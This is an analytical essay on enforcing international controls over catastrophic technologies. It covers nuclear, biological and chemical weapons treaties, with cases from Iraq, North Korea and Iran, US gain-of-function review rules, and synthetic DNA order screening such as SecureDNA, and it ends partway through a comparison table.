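Bostrom argues for global governance because a single state that stays out could defeat a scheme that most states have joined. If one malicious release of a pathogen could kill billions, every state would have to prevent its citizens from releasing it. Bostrom calls a state that refuses "a delinquent member of the international community", even if it governs admirably in other respects and refuses because its constitution protects privacy. He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, except that the danger to other countries would be far larger.

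The earlier example of 8,000 plotters among 8 billion people, in which the surveillance system missed 8, supports him. If a country of 80 million people stayed out, about 80 plotters would live there unwatched, and others could move there. Even a country of 8 million would have about 8 unwatched plotters, as many as the system missed in the rest of the world.

Full participation would also be hard to maintain. If each of the United Nations' 193 members had a 99 per cent chance of complying in a given year, independently of the others, all would comply in only about 14 per cent of years. The argument is weaker where a project needs a scarce material, because a state outside the scheme may be unable to get that material.

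Bostrom's answer is an authority that can compel every state to take part. He says that if it disarmed every state, it could keep some nuclear weapons itself in case anyone tried to rebuild. He also says that a single superpower could impose a solution. In a note, he adds that this may be faster than negotiation, but that a state able to impose its will on everyone else would already be a weak or latent form of global government. A worried country therefore cannot simply choose this option. It would also leave nobody able to refuse the dominant state's own dangerous projects.

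Negotiation also has a poor record. Decades of talks produced only limited nuclear disarmament, even though both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and Bostrom estimates that nuclear weapons cost the world well over US$10 trillion.

### Objections to compelling a state

A treaty normally binds only the states that join it, so calling a state delinquent assumes it has a duty that it may never have accepted. Bostrom could reply that sovereignty does not include a right to endanger everyone else. The UN Charter also allows the Security Council to bind all members. The council used this power in 2004 to adopt Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass laws banning terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Some governments complained that the council's fifteen members were legislating for the world. The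 resolution is a precedent for requiring national laws, but hardly for letting foreign officials watch people in their homes.

States may consent more readily if inspectors can see only what they need to. *Security without Dystopia* gives the example of a treaty in which the United States and Russia agreed to surveillance flights over each other's military sites, with limits on the number of flights and the types of camera. But states can easily withdraw this consent. The United States left the treaty in 2020, and Russia left in 2021.

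Enforcers can also lack legitimacy, because powerful states often exempt themselves from the rules. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* describes different inspection rules for countries with nuclear weapons. In India, Israel and Pakistan, inspectors check only specified items and facilities. In China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, they check selected facilities under voluntary agreements that let governments withdraw material. Other states have to accept inspection of all their nuclear material, and can reasonably ask why. Inspectors depend on local cooperation, which a government is less likely to give if it thinks the rules are unfair.

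Compulsion may also mean war. Suppose attacking a suspected project would kill 1 million people and the project, if real, would kill 100 million. If only deaths count and attacks always succeed, an attack would be worthwhile whenever the project had more than a 1 per cent chance of being real. Governments that acted at that threshold would fight 99 mistaken wars for every war that stopped a real project.

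The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that such mistakes happen. The United States and Britain claimed that Iraq had kept or revived its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors in the country had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and wanted several more months. The United States and Britain invaded without waiting for them, and the occupying forces found no such programme either.

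### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed a way around the enforcement problem in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to reactors. The proposal built on a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a panel of advisers led by David Lilienthal. They reasoned that a state wanting a bomb would have to seize the authority's plants openly, which would warn other states in time to respond.

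Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan at the UN, added a demand for swift punishment of violators. He also wanted to remove the Security Council veto in atomic matters, so that the permanent members could not use it to protect themselves or their allies.

The Soviet Union objected to losing its veto in an organization where the United States could usually count on a majority. It also objected to having to open its territory to the authority and give up building a bomb while the Americans kept theirs until the controls were working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed banning and destroying the weapons first. The Americans rejected this because nobody could yet check that others were obeying. Stalin had already ordered his own bomb and had little reason to accept a permanent disadvantage.

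The UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union later vetoed it in the Security Council and tested a bomb in 1949. Bostrom notes that most of the scientists who had built the American bomb favoured such plans, but by then they had little influence.

Removing the veto would have made it easier to vote for punishment, but not to punish a great power without a war. The failure also suggests that a scheme should not require one rival to give up its main protection long before the other does.

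### What the treaties allow

Later treaties left the Security Council veto in place. They differ in what inspectors may see and in who judges a complaint.

| | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty in force since | 1970 | 1975 | 1997 |
| Routine inspections | Yes | None | Yes |
| Inspections of undeclared sites | Possible, with wider powers where a state has accepted them | None | Any member can demand one |
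| Who handles a suspected violation | The inspectorate's board, then the Security Council | The Security Council | The treaty's own members, then the UN in grave cases |
| Notice required to leave | Three months | Three months | 90 days |

### How quickly nuclear inspectors need to act

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It plans these inspections, known as safeguards, around a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines this as roughly the amount that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for unavoidable losses in manufacturing. The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into metal parts for a bomb.

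| Starting material | Significant quantity | Time to make the metal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

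These times apply to a state that already has working plants, has practised with substitute materials, and has made and tested the other parts of the bomb. They do not include moving the material to the plant or assembling the weapon.

*Detection time* is an estimate of how long inspectors have to discover one of the steps. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, it should roughly match the time a state would need to make the metal parts. The IAEA's traditional goals have been one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for irradiated fuel, and a year for less enriched uranium. A state that took plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection could finish the parts about three weeks before the next one. The inspectors would probably discover the theft, and the prospect of discovery may deter it, but other governments would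 learn of it too late to stop the state from making the parts.

A state can also try to deceive the inspectors. The glossary lists methods such as falsifying records, substituting dummy fuel assemblies, and borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors leave. Because a state can take small amounts over many months, inspectors have to watch for slow losses as well as sudden ones.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

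Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly checked the material that governments had declared. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in places the inspectors did not visit, including other buildings at Tuwaitha. One of their methods used large electromagnets. The United States had abandoned this method after the Second World War and published most of the details.

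After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the reactor fuel that inspectors were monitoring, but the 1991 war interrupted it. Inspectors learned the extent of Iraq's secret nuclear work only after its defeat, when the Security Council gave them far broader powers and Iraqi defectors told them where to look. Even then, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when an inspection team tried to photograph trucks carrying enrichment equipment.

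The IAEA responded in 1993 with Programme 93+2, a set of proposals for checking that declarations were complete as well as correct. It could adopt some of them under its existing powers. The others needed new legal authority, which led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, which each state may choose to accept. The protocol requires states to declare more of their nuclear activities and gives inspectors access to more places, often with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also collect dust and other samples, which may reveal traces of undeclared work. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) conclude that the changes since 1991 have made safeguards much more effective.

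A state that accepts the IAEA's Additional Protocol can benefit from less intensive inspections at some of its facilities if the agency finds no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activity in the country. But a government planning to cheat can decline the protocol, so the strongest inspection rules may not apply where they would be most useful.

### North Korea's withdrawal

Detecting a violation may achieve little when a state can leave the treaty, as happened with North Korea. The country joined the NPT in 1985 but let inspectors begin work only in 1992. They soon found evidence that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

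The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before that period ended, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and new reactors. American officials had considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but they thought an attack could start a war in which North Korean artillery would shell Seoul.

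The agreement collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, claiming it had to wait only the one day left over from its 1993 notice. The IAEA reported the matter to the Security Council, which imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

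A notice period helps only if other states act during it. A prepared state might turn separated plutonium into bomb parts in one to three weeks, before a three-month notice period ends. A stronger treaty could require a departing state to return materials and equipment it obtained as a member, or keep them under inspection, but someone would still have to enforce that rule after the state had left.

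### Iran after the bombing

In Iran's case, governments used force before the Security Council had agreed on anything. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, mainly because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The IAEA had investigated the traces for years, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June, and the United States soon joined.

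Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. That would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran would have to enrich it further, to the roughly 90 per cent usual in weapons. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known enrichment plants, but the IAEA does not know how much of the uranium survived. It believes more than 200 kg is at one site.

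Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that inspectors were due to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. They have never seen the plant and cannot confirm exactly where it is.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers again hit nuclear sites. In a November report described in Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. By then, inspectors had been without normal access for about 17 months. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month. Because of the bombing, Iran would probably need much longer to build a weapon, but the bombing also made it harder for other governments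 to tell whether Iran was building one.

The two sides disagree about who should act next. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran says that the attacks made safe access impossible and that it will accept inspections only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argued that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, and said Iran had built underground sites because of the threat of attack (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Whatever Iran's intentions, a state that expects to be bombed has an obvious reason to put its facilities where they are harder to see.

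On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) contrasts this with 2006, when the council responded to an earlier referral by ordering Iran to halt some nuclear activities and then imposing several rounds of sanctions. The procedure was much the same in both years, but in 2006 the permanent members were willing to act together.

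The council has also voted 11 to 2 to put Iran on its agenda, according to Yeni Safak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Russia and China voted against and could not veto the decision because it was procedural, but they can veto sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the IAEA board's referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

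Iran may also leave the NPT. On 23 November, TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* quoted a senior member of parliament as saying that legislators had drafted the bills and would pass one quickly if the country's leaders decided to withdraw. The threat gives Iran bargaining power and makes other governments' choice harder, since more pressure could end the few inspections that continue at the Bushehr power plant.

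### Biological weapons without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and was one of the three governments that kept its official texts. Around the time the convention took effect, the Soviet Union was greatly expanding a secret biological weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research.

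In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected an accident at a weapons plant and asked for an explanation. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Other governments had a strong warning but no right to visit the site, and a complaint to the Security Council would have faced a Soviet veto. Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it, but Russia did not admit violating the Biological Weapons Convention until 1992.

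Britain, Russia and the United States then arranged visits to one another's facilities, but the visits lapsed in the mid-1990s without Western inspectors gaining access to Russia's military laboratories. Negotiators spent several years drafting inspection rules for the convention itself. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the rules would not catch cheats and could expose commercial and defence secrets. The argument has some force, because a laboratory can use much of the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons, and can destroy a small culture quickly. Even so, inspectors at Sverdlovsk could have examined the victims' bodies and the pattern of infections, evidence that later helped independent scientists trace the outbreak to the laboratory.

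In 2022, Russia used the Biological Weapons Convention's complaint procedure to accuse the United States and Ukraine of running a biological weapons programme, and asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The convention has no standing inspectorate, so governments had to judge the accusation largely by whom they trusted.

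### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members much stronger rights. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), routinely visits declared sites. In 2023 it confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Any member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a *challenge inspection* at any site on the other's territory.

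The suspected state cannot refuse the inspection. The OPCW's 41-member executive council can stop it only if at least 31 members vote against it within 12 hours. In the Security Council, by contrast, a single permanent member can prevent enforcement.

The inspected state can still protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment or limiting which rooms the inspectors enter. It may also negotiate over access for up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country. That is enough time to hide documents or clean a small laboratory, though inspectors can watch the exits and would probably notice if the state tried to move a large stockpile.

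More than 25 years after the convention took effect, no member had requested a challenge inspection. Members may fear that a request would reveal how their spies learned of a site, or provoke a demand to inspect their own facilities. They may also fear that inspectors would find nothing, making a cheating member appear compliant. Asking questions quietly through diplomats is easier, too. The procedure might still deter cheating, but nobody can measure how much, and officials may hesitate to use it for the first time in a crisis.

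Syria is the clearest test of the Chemical Weapons Convention's consequences. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. Inspectors oversaw the removal and destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. This was a considerable achievement, but investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had since used chemical weapons.

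In 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the UN investigation that had blamed Syria for chemical attacks. The following year the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, who have no vetoes, voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for such attacks in Syria. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. A treaty's members can therefore reach a judgement and impose a penalty without the Security Council, but this penalty was slight for a government fighting for its survival.

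### Using what outsiders need

Members of a scheme can pressure states outside it by refusing to trade with them. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals barred its members from trading the controlled substances with countries that had not joined. A country that wanted these substances from the main producers therefore had a reason to join, and every UN member eventually did. The Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members, and by the mid-2020s only four countries remained outside it.

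Trade restrictions avoid some of the problems of force. A mistaken embargo is easier to reverse than a mistaken bombing, and the suppliers do not need to enter the other country. Restrictions also limit a project's supplies before inspectors have found the project. But they require the main suppliers to agree, and they can hurt people who had no part in their government's decision.

Restrictions fail when an outsider can do without the suppliers. Iraq got around controls on modern enrichment equipment by using an old method whose parts were easier to buy or make. North Korea had its own uranium and built nuclear weapons despite its isolation. A supplier's refusal is most useful before a state has gathered a stockpile or learned to make the missing item itself, when the evidence of a dangerous project may still be weak.

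## Worked case: pathogen research and synthetic DNA

Biologists depend on suppliers too. A laboratory that needs a gene usually sends the sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it back. In 2002 researchers in New York announced that they had built live poliovirus from chemicals, using its published sequence. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history of American screening with that experiment.

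Bostrom suggests having only a few, closely monitored DNA suppliers, background checks and monitoring for staff in some laboratories, licences for amateur biologists, and limits on access to some advanced instruments and information. These measures don't determine who should decide whether a risky experiment goes ahead. In the best-known dispute about that question, the researchers had already finished the experiments when the approvers first saw them.

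### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams separately made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led the team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both projects.

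The teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them. In December 2011 the board, which could only advise, unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit the details that would let others repeat the work. *Science* replied that its decision would depend on whether the government could get the omitted details to scientists who needed them.

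Nobody found a quick way to do that. Partly for this reason, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board met again at the end of March and read revised versions. Fouchier had also explained that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than many had assumed. This time the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and supported Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers appeared within three months.

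Twelve votes out of 18 is two-thirds, so a three-quarters requirement would have blocked Fouchier's paper. New evidence is a good reason to change a vote, but the members had all heard much the same evidence. Michael Osterholm, who voted against the paper, complained afterwards that the agenda and choice of speakers had favoured publication. If he was right, secret ballots would not have helped, because every member relied on the same briefing.

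The board was also too late to keep the work secret. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011, and the journals' reviewers had read the manuscripts. Unlike the board, the Dutch government had legal power over Fouchier. It told him he needed an export licence to send his revised paper abroad, and granted it in April.

### How Washington reviews a proposal

The United States now tries to make the decision before the work begins. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which replaced earlier policies dating back to 2012. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. The seven include making the agent spread more easily and changing which species it can infect.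 No panel can approve such work. A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, could have one of these outcomes but may go ahead after a review. A proposal goes through the following steps:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the project falls into either category and signs a statement.
2. If it might, the researcher and a review body at the institution, with at least five expert members, weigh the risks against the benefits. An official at the institution certifies the application under penalty of law.
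3. The funding agency checks the statement. If it is considering paying for the project, it asks for a full assessment and a plan to keep the work out of the forbidden category.
4. A single national review body studies these documents and makes a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days.
5. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the institution reviews the work at least once a year. Researchers who find that it may have crossed into the forbidden category must stop immediately and report this within 24 hours.

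A project that needs the national body's review cannot receive money until the body makes its recommendation, and until then the delay has the same effect as a refusal. Department heads can request a 30-day review for a declared health or agricultural emergency, or for work "critical to national security". The national security exception is easier to apply too broadly, because outsiders may be unable to check whether the work qualifies.

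The parties are less independent than the number of steps suggests. The applicant helps write the risk assessment, and the national body judges the project largely from that document. The funding agencies set up the national body, although it must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. Law enforcement and intelligence agencies can contribute their own information, so the body has at least one source the applicant does not control. But the agencies and the national body all belong to the executive branch, and the Executive Office of the President approves the plans for carrying out the policy. A president who wanted a project to go ahead could put pressure on every party outside the university.

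Much also depends on the researcher's first statement. The national body may audit up to 25 per cent of the statements declaring that a project is harmless, but the policy sets no minimum. Suppose the institution and the agency each catch half of all false statements, independently of each other, and an audit catches every false statement it examines. About 19 per cent of false statements would then get through with audits at the maximum rate, compared with 25 per cent with no audits.

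Researchers who fail to recognize and report dangerous work can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. This encourages them to be careful, but it may also lead them to refer every doubtful case to the national body, leaving it less time for the most dangerous ones. The two categories of work are hard to tell apart, since one covers work with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and the other covers work that "could potentially" have one. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who support tighter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion.

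The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy and, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads it as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. That seems right, since both teams changed how the virus spread. Other experts, quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), worry that restricting carefully regulated research will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Their objection is stronger against the ban than against the review, because the national body can weigh the benefits only of projects eligible for its review.

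The policy has little power over work that uses no federal money. Institutions that receive federal funds for biology must report any privately funded research of this kind once a year, and they have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review bodies. The government only encourages other institutions to adopt similar procedures, and it acknowledges that a complete ban would require a new law. An earlier suspension of federal funding for potentially dangerous work stays in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review procedures exist.

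### Checking the people in the laboratory

Project review does little to stop a scientist from misusing material from an approved project. The United States already requires anyone who handles certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, to pass an FBI check. The FBI looks for disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal record, which most people with bad intentions don't have.

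In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a trusted expert on defending people against anthrax.

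Repeated checks and a rule against working alone would protect better than a single check at hiring, though a colleague may not know what an experienced scientist is doing. Background checks also cover only people who need access to a regulated laboratory, and someone who orders DNA from a company may never enter one.

### From an order to a refusal

A careful DNA supplier checks both the sequence and the customer. Gammack, an executive at a company that makes DNA, describes the process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Software compares the order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the purpose of the order before deciding whether to make the DNA.

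Most matches should have an innocent explanation, since vaccine researchers also need pathogen genes. The human reviewer therefore asks much the same questions as a research panel, but with less time and information about the project. The reviewer also works for a company that earns nothing from an order it refuses. Gammack says screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means giving up revenue.

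False alarms do far less damage here than under universal surveillance. If 200,000 customers ordered DNA in a year and the system wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of them, it would flag 200 innocent people. Surveillance of the whole world with the same error rate would flag 8 million. A wrongly flagged customer also faces a few questions and perhaps a late delivery, rather than a visit from the police.

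The cost of screening depends mainly on how many orders need human attention. If a supplier receives 50,000 orders a year, the software flags 1 per cent of them, and each flagged order takes half an hour to resolve, staff would spend 250 hours a year on reviews. A small company would notice that expense, and some of its competitors might spend nothing on screening.

Reputable suppliers began to coordinate before governments required it. Companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common procedure for checking orders, keeping records and contacting the authorities, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Diggans (2025) reports in *Protecting DNA Data Storage Biosecurity for an Abiological Application* that the consortium had 40 members from 10 countries by 2025. The consortium has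 long estimated that its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. This figure measures capacity rather than the number of suppliers, and a few large companies make much of the DNA.

### Screening an order without reading it

A supplier may not want to show its customers' orders to an outside screening service, because the sequences can be valuable trade secrets. The service may not want to show the supplier its list of hazards, because the list could help somebody choose a weapon. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) presents SecureDNA, a free system designed to keep both the orders and the list secret. SecureDNA also keeps the list up to date as scientists discover new threats.

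SecureDNA uses a form of secret sharing to divide a secret key among several servers. The supplier's computer cuts the order into short, overlapping stretches and turns each one into a number. The servers help the computer encode these numbers, and a separate database compares them with hazards encoded using the same key.

The shares from the earlier secret-sharing example show how this works. The secret key was 7, three parties held the shares 10, 2 and 5, and any two could act together. Suppose the number 2 represents one stretch of the order. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23.

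1. The supplier disguises the 2 by raising it to a randomly chosen power, in this case 3. It sends the result, 8, to the first two servers.
2. The first server raises 8 to the power of its share, 10, and returns 3. The second raises 8 to the power of its share, 2, and returns 18.
3. The supplier squares the first answer and divides it by the second, which gives 12. This is the number it would have got by raising 8 to the seventh power, but it has not learned that the key is 7.
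4. The supplier removes its disguise by raising 12 to the fourth power. (Raising a number to the third power and then the fourth restores it, because powers of these numbers repeat every 11 steps.) The result is 13, which is also 2 to the seventh power.

The supplier sends 13 to the database. If one of the hazards is also 2, its encoded form is 13 and the database reports a match. The key servers received only the disguised number, 8, the database received only 13, and the supplier never saw the list. With numbers as long as those in real cryptography, nobody could work out the key from these exchanges.

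Two dishonest operators could still combine their shares and recover the key. With a copy of the encoded list, they could then check whether any sequence they suspected was on it by encoding that sequence and looking for a match. If they also had a supplier's encoded orders, they could test whether a customer had bought a particular gene. Running the two servers in different countries would not divide power if one owner controlled both. A supplier could also try to learn the list by guessing, so the operators need to limit the number of queries.

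*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* reports a trial on 67 million base pairs (the "letters" of double-stranded DNA) made by suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. That is roughly 67,000 genes, at about 1,000 base pairs per gene. The trial measured the system's speed and its specificity, meaning how reliably it leaves harmless DNA alone. Specificity matters to suppliers because false alarms cost them money. Because the trial used ordinary orders, it cannot show what share of dangerous orders the system would catch.

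The system can flag an order that matches a hazard, but a person still has to decide whether the customer has a good reason for placing it. That person will probably have to learn the customer's identity and something about the research, so the privacy protection applies mainly to the large majority of orders, which match no hazard.

### What governments require

The United States has the most detailed rules. In April 2024 the White House published a framework that required federally funded biologists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after his deadline. It takes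 full effect in October 2027.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| What suppliers screen | Each stretch of 200 nucleotides | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Who chooses the software | The supplier | The supplier, from screeners that a federal agency has verified |
| Who reports suspicious orders | The supplier | The screener and the supplier |
| Machines in the buyer's laboratory | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized |

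The 2024 rules would have become stricter in October 2026 anyway, according to guidance for suppliers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). SecureDNA already goes further than the new minimum by screening orders as short as 30 base pairs (pairs of nucleotides, the letters of a DNA strand).

The change in reporting may matter more than the change in length. Under the old rules, a supplier that wanted to keep a customer could choose not to report a flagged order. Now the screening service must report flagged orders to federal authorities itself, so they can still be reported if one party stays silent. This second channel is independent only if the supplier does not own the screening service. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will also test screeners and suppliers, which previously vouched for themselves. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium,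 whose members come from industry, universities and government, had asked for screening that outsiders could verify (EBRC, 2025).

Buyers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. But these penalties work only on people who want federal funding. NTI notes that the policy is meant to encourage screening of all orders but provides no way to enforce it. A later president could also revise the policy, and NIST's duties depend on available funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work.

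Other governments have moved more slowly. Peresson's 2025 survey, *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape*, found no global rule requiring suppliers to screen. The United Kingdom issued guidance in 2024 that asked companies to screen but did not require them to. The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to the American advocacy group ARI (2026). The proposal will become binding only if the European Parliament and the member governments adopt it.

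Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening, even without a treaty, so that they can keep selling to American buyers. This incentive resembles that of the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, but it is weaker because foreign suppliers that ignore the rules can still sell to privately funded American laboratories.

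### Suppliers that do not screen

Under present rules, one company that accepts a dangerous order can undo the caution of all the others. This is the unilateralist's curse with a commercial motive added, since the company is paid for filling the order. Gammack asks for compulsory rules partly because suppliers that skip screening can win business from those that screen.

FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter supporting these requirements, whose signatories include DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to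 combine this bill with a similar one in the House and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027.

The large suppliers' support deserves some caution, because they already pay for screening and would benefit from a rule that made their competitors pay too. Hopkins lists regulatory capture by the industry among the problems that lawmakers have to solve. But the suppliers' interest matches the public's on the main point, since neither gains from a competitor that doesn't screen its orders.

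Researchers' tests show that existing screening misses some orders it should stop. The think tank IFP set targets for 2030 in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) restate them in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. The targets are for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and for 90 per cent to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies only to suppliers that screen, barely meeting both targets would leave about 28 per cent of suppliers either not screening or failing the test. These suppliers might be small and have few customers, but someone planning an attack would need only one of them to fill an order.

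For that reason, another target is that a would-be attacker should not be able to tell which suppliers would let an order through. This conflicts with public accountability, because if NIST published each company's test results, dishonest customers could use them to find the worst suppliers as easily as honest customers could use them to avoid those suppliers. A reasonable compromise would be to publish results for the industry as a whole, tell each company its own, and suspend any company that failed repeatedly.

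### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

Bostrom's preference for monitored suppliers over privately owned machines is becoming harder to satisfy. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024) reports that by late 2024 a machine the size of a small refrigerator could make short strands of DNA on a laboratory bench, and that new methods could make later models much more capable. Researchers like these machines because they don't have to wait for a delivery, but this also means that no supplier can question the order.

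The 2026 policy requires new machines to have a built-in check that prevents them from making anything until a verified screener authorizes the job. A fault at the screening service could therefore stop legitimate work in many laboratories at once, and the policy allows limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified. Each exception makes the machine more dependable for its owner but weakens the check. Unlike the equipment of a company that makes DNA to order, the machine also sits in its owner's building for years, so its safeguards have to withstand tampering by the person they are meant to restrain.

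The rule also leaves out machines that laboratories already own. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warned that many of these remain open to misuse. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer replacements but does not require it. A compulsory buyback would cost money, but the longer governments wait, the more machines there will be. Monrad and colleagues write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

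### Which conditions the two checks meet

The research policy and DNA screening fail in different places.

| Condition | Review of research | Screening of DNA orders |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers hear of the activity in time | Usually, if researchers classify federally funded work correctly | Yes, where the supplier screens |
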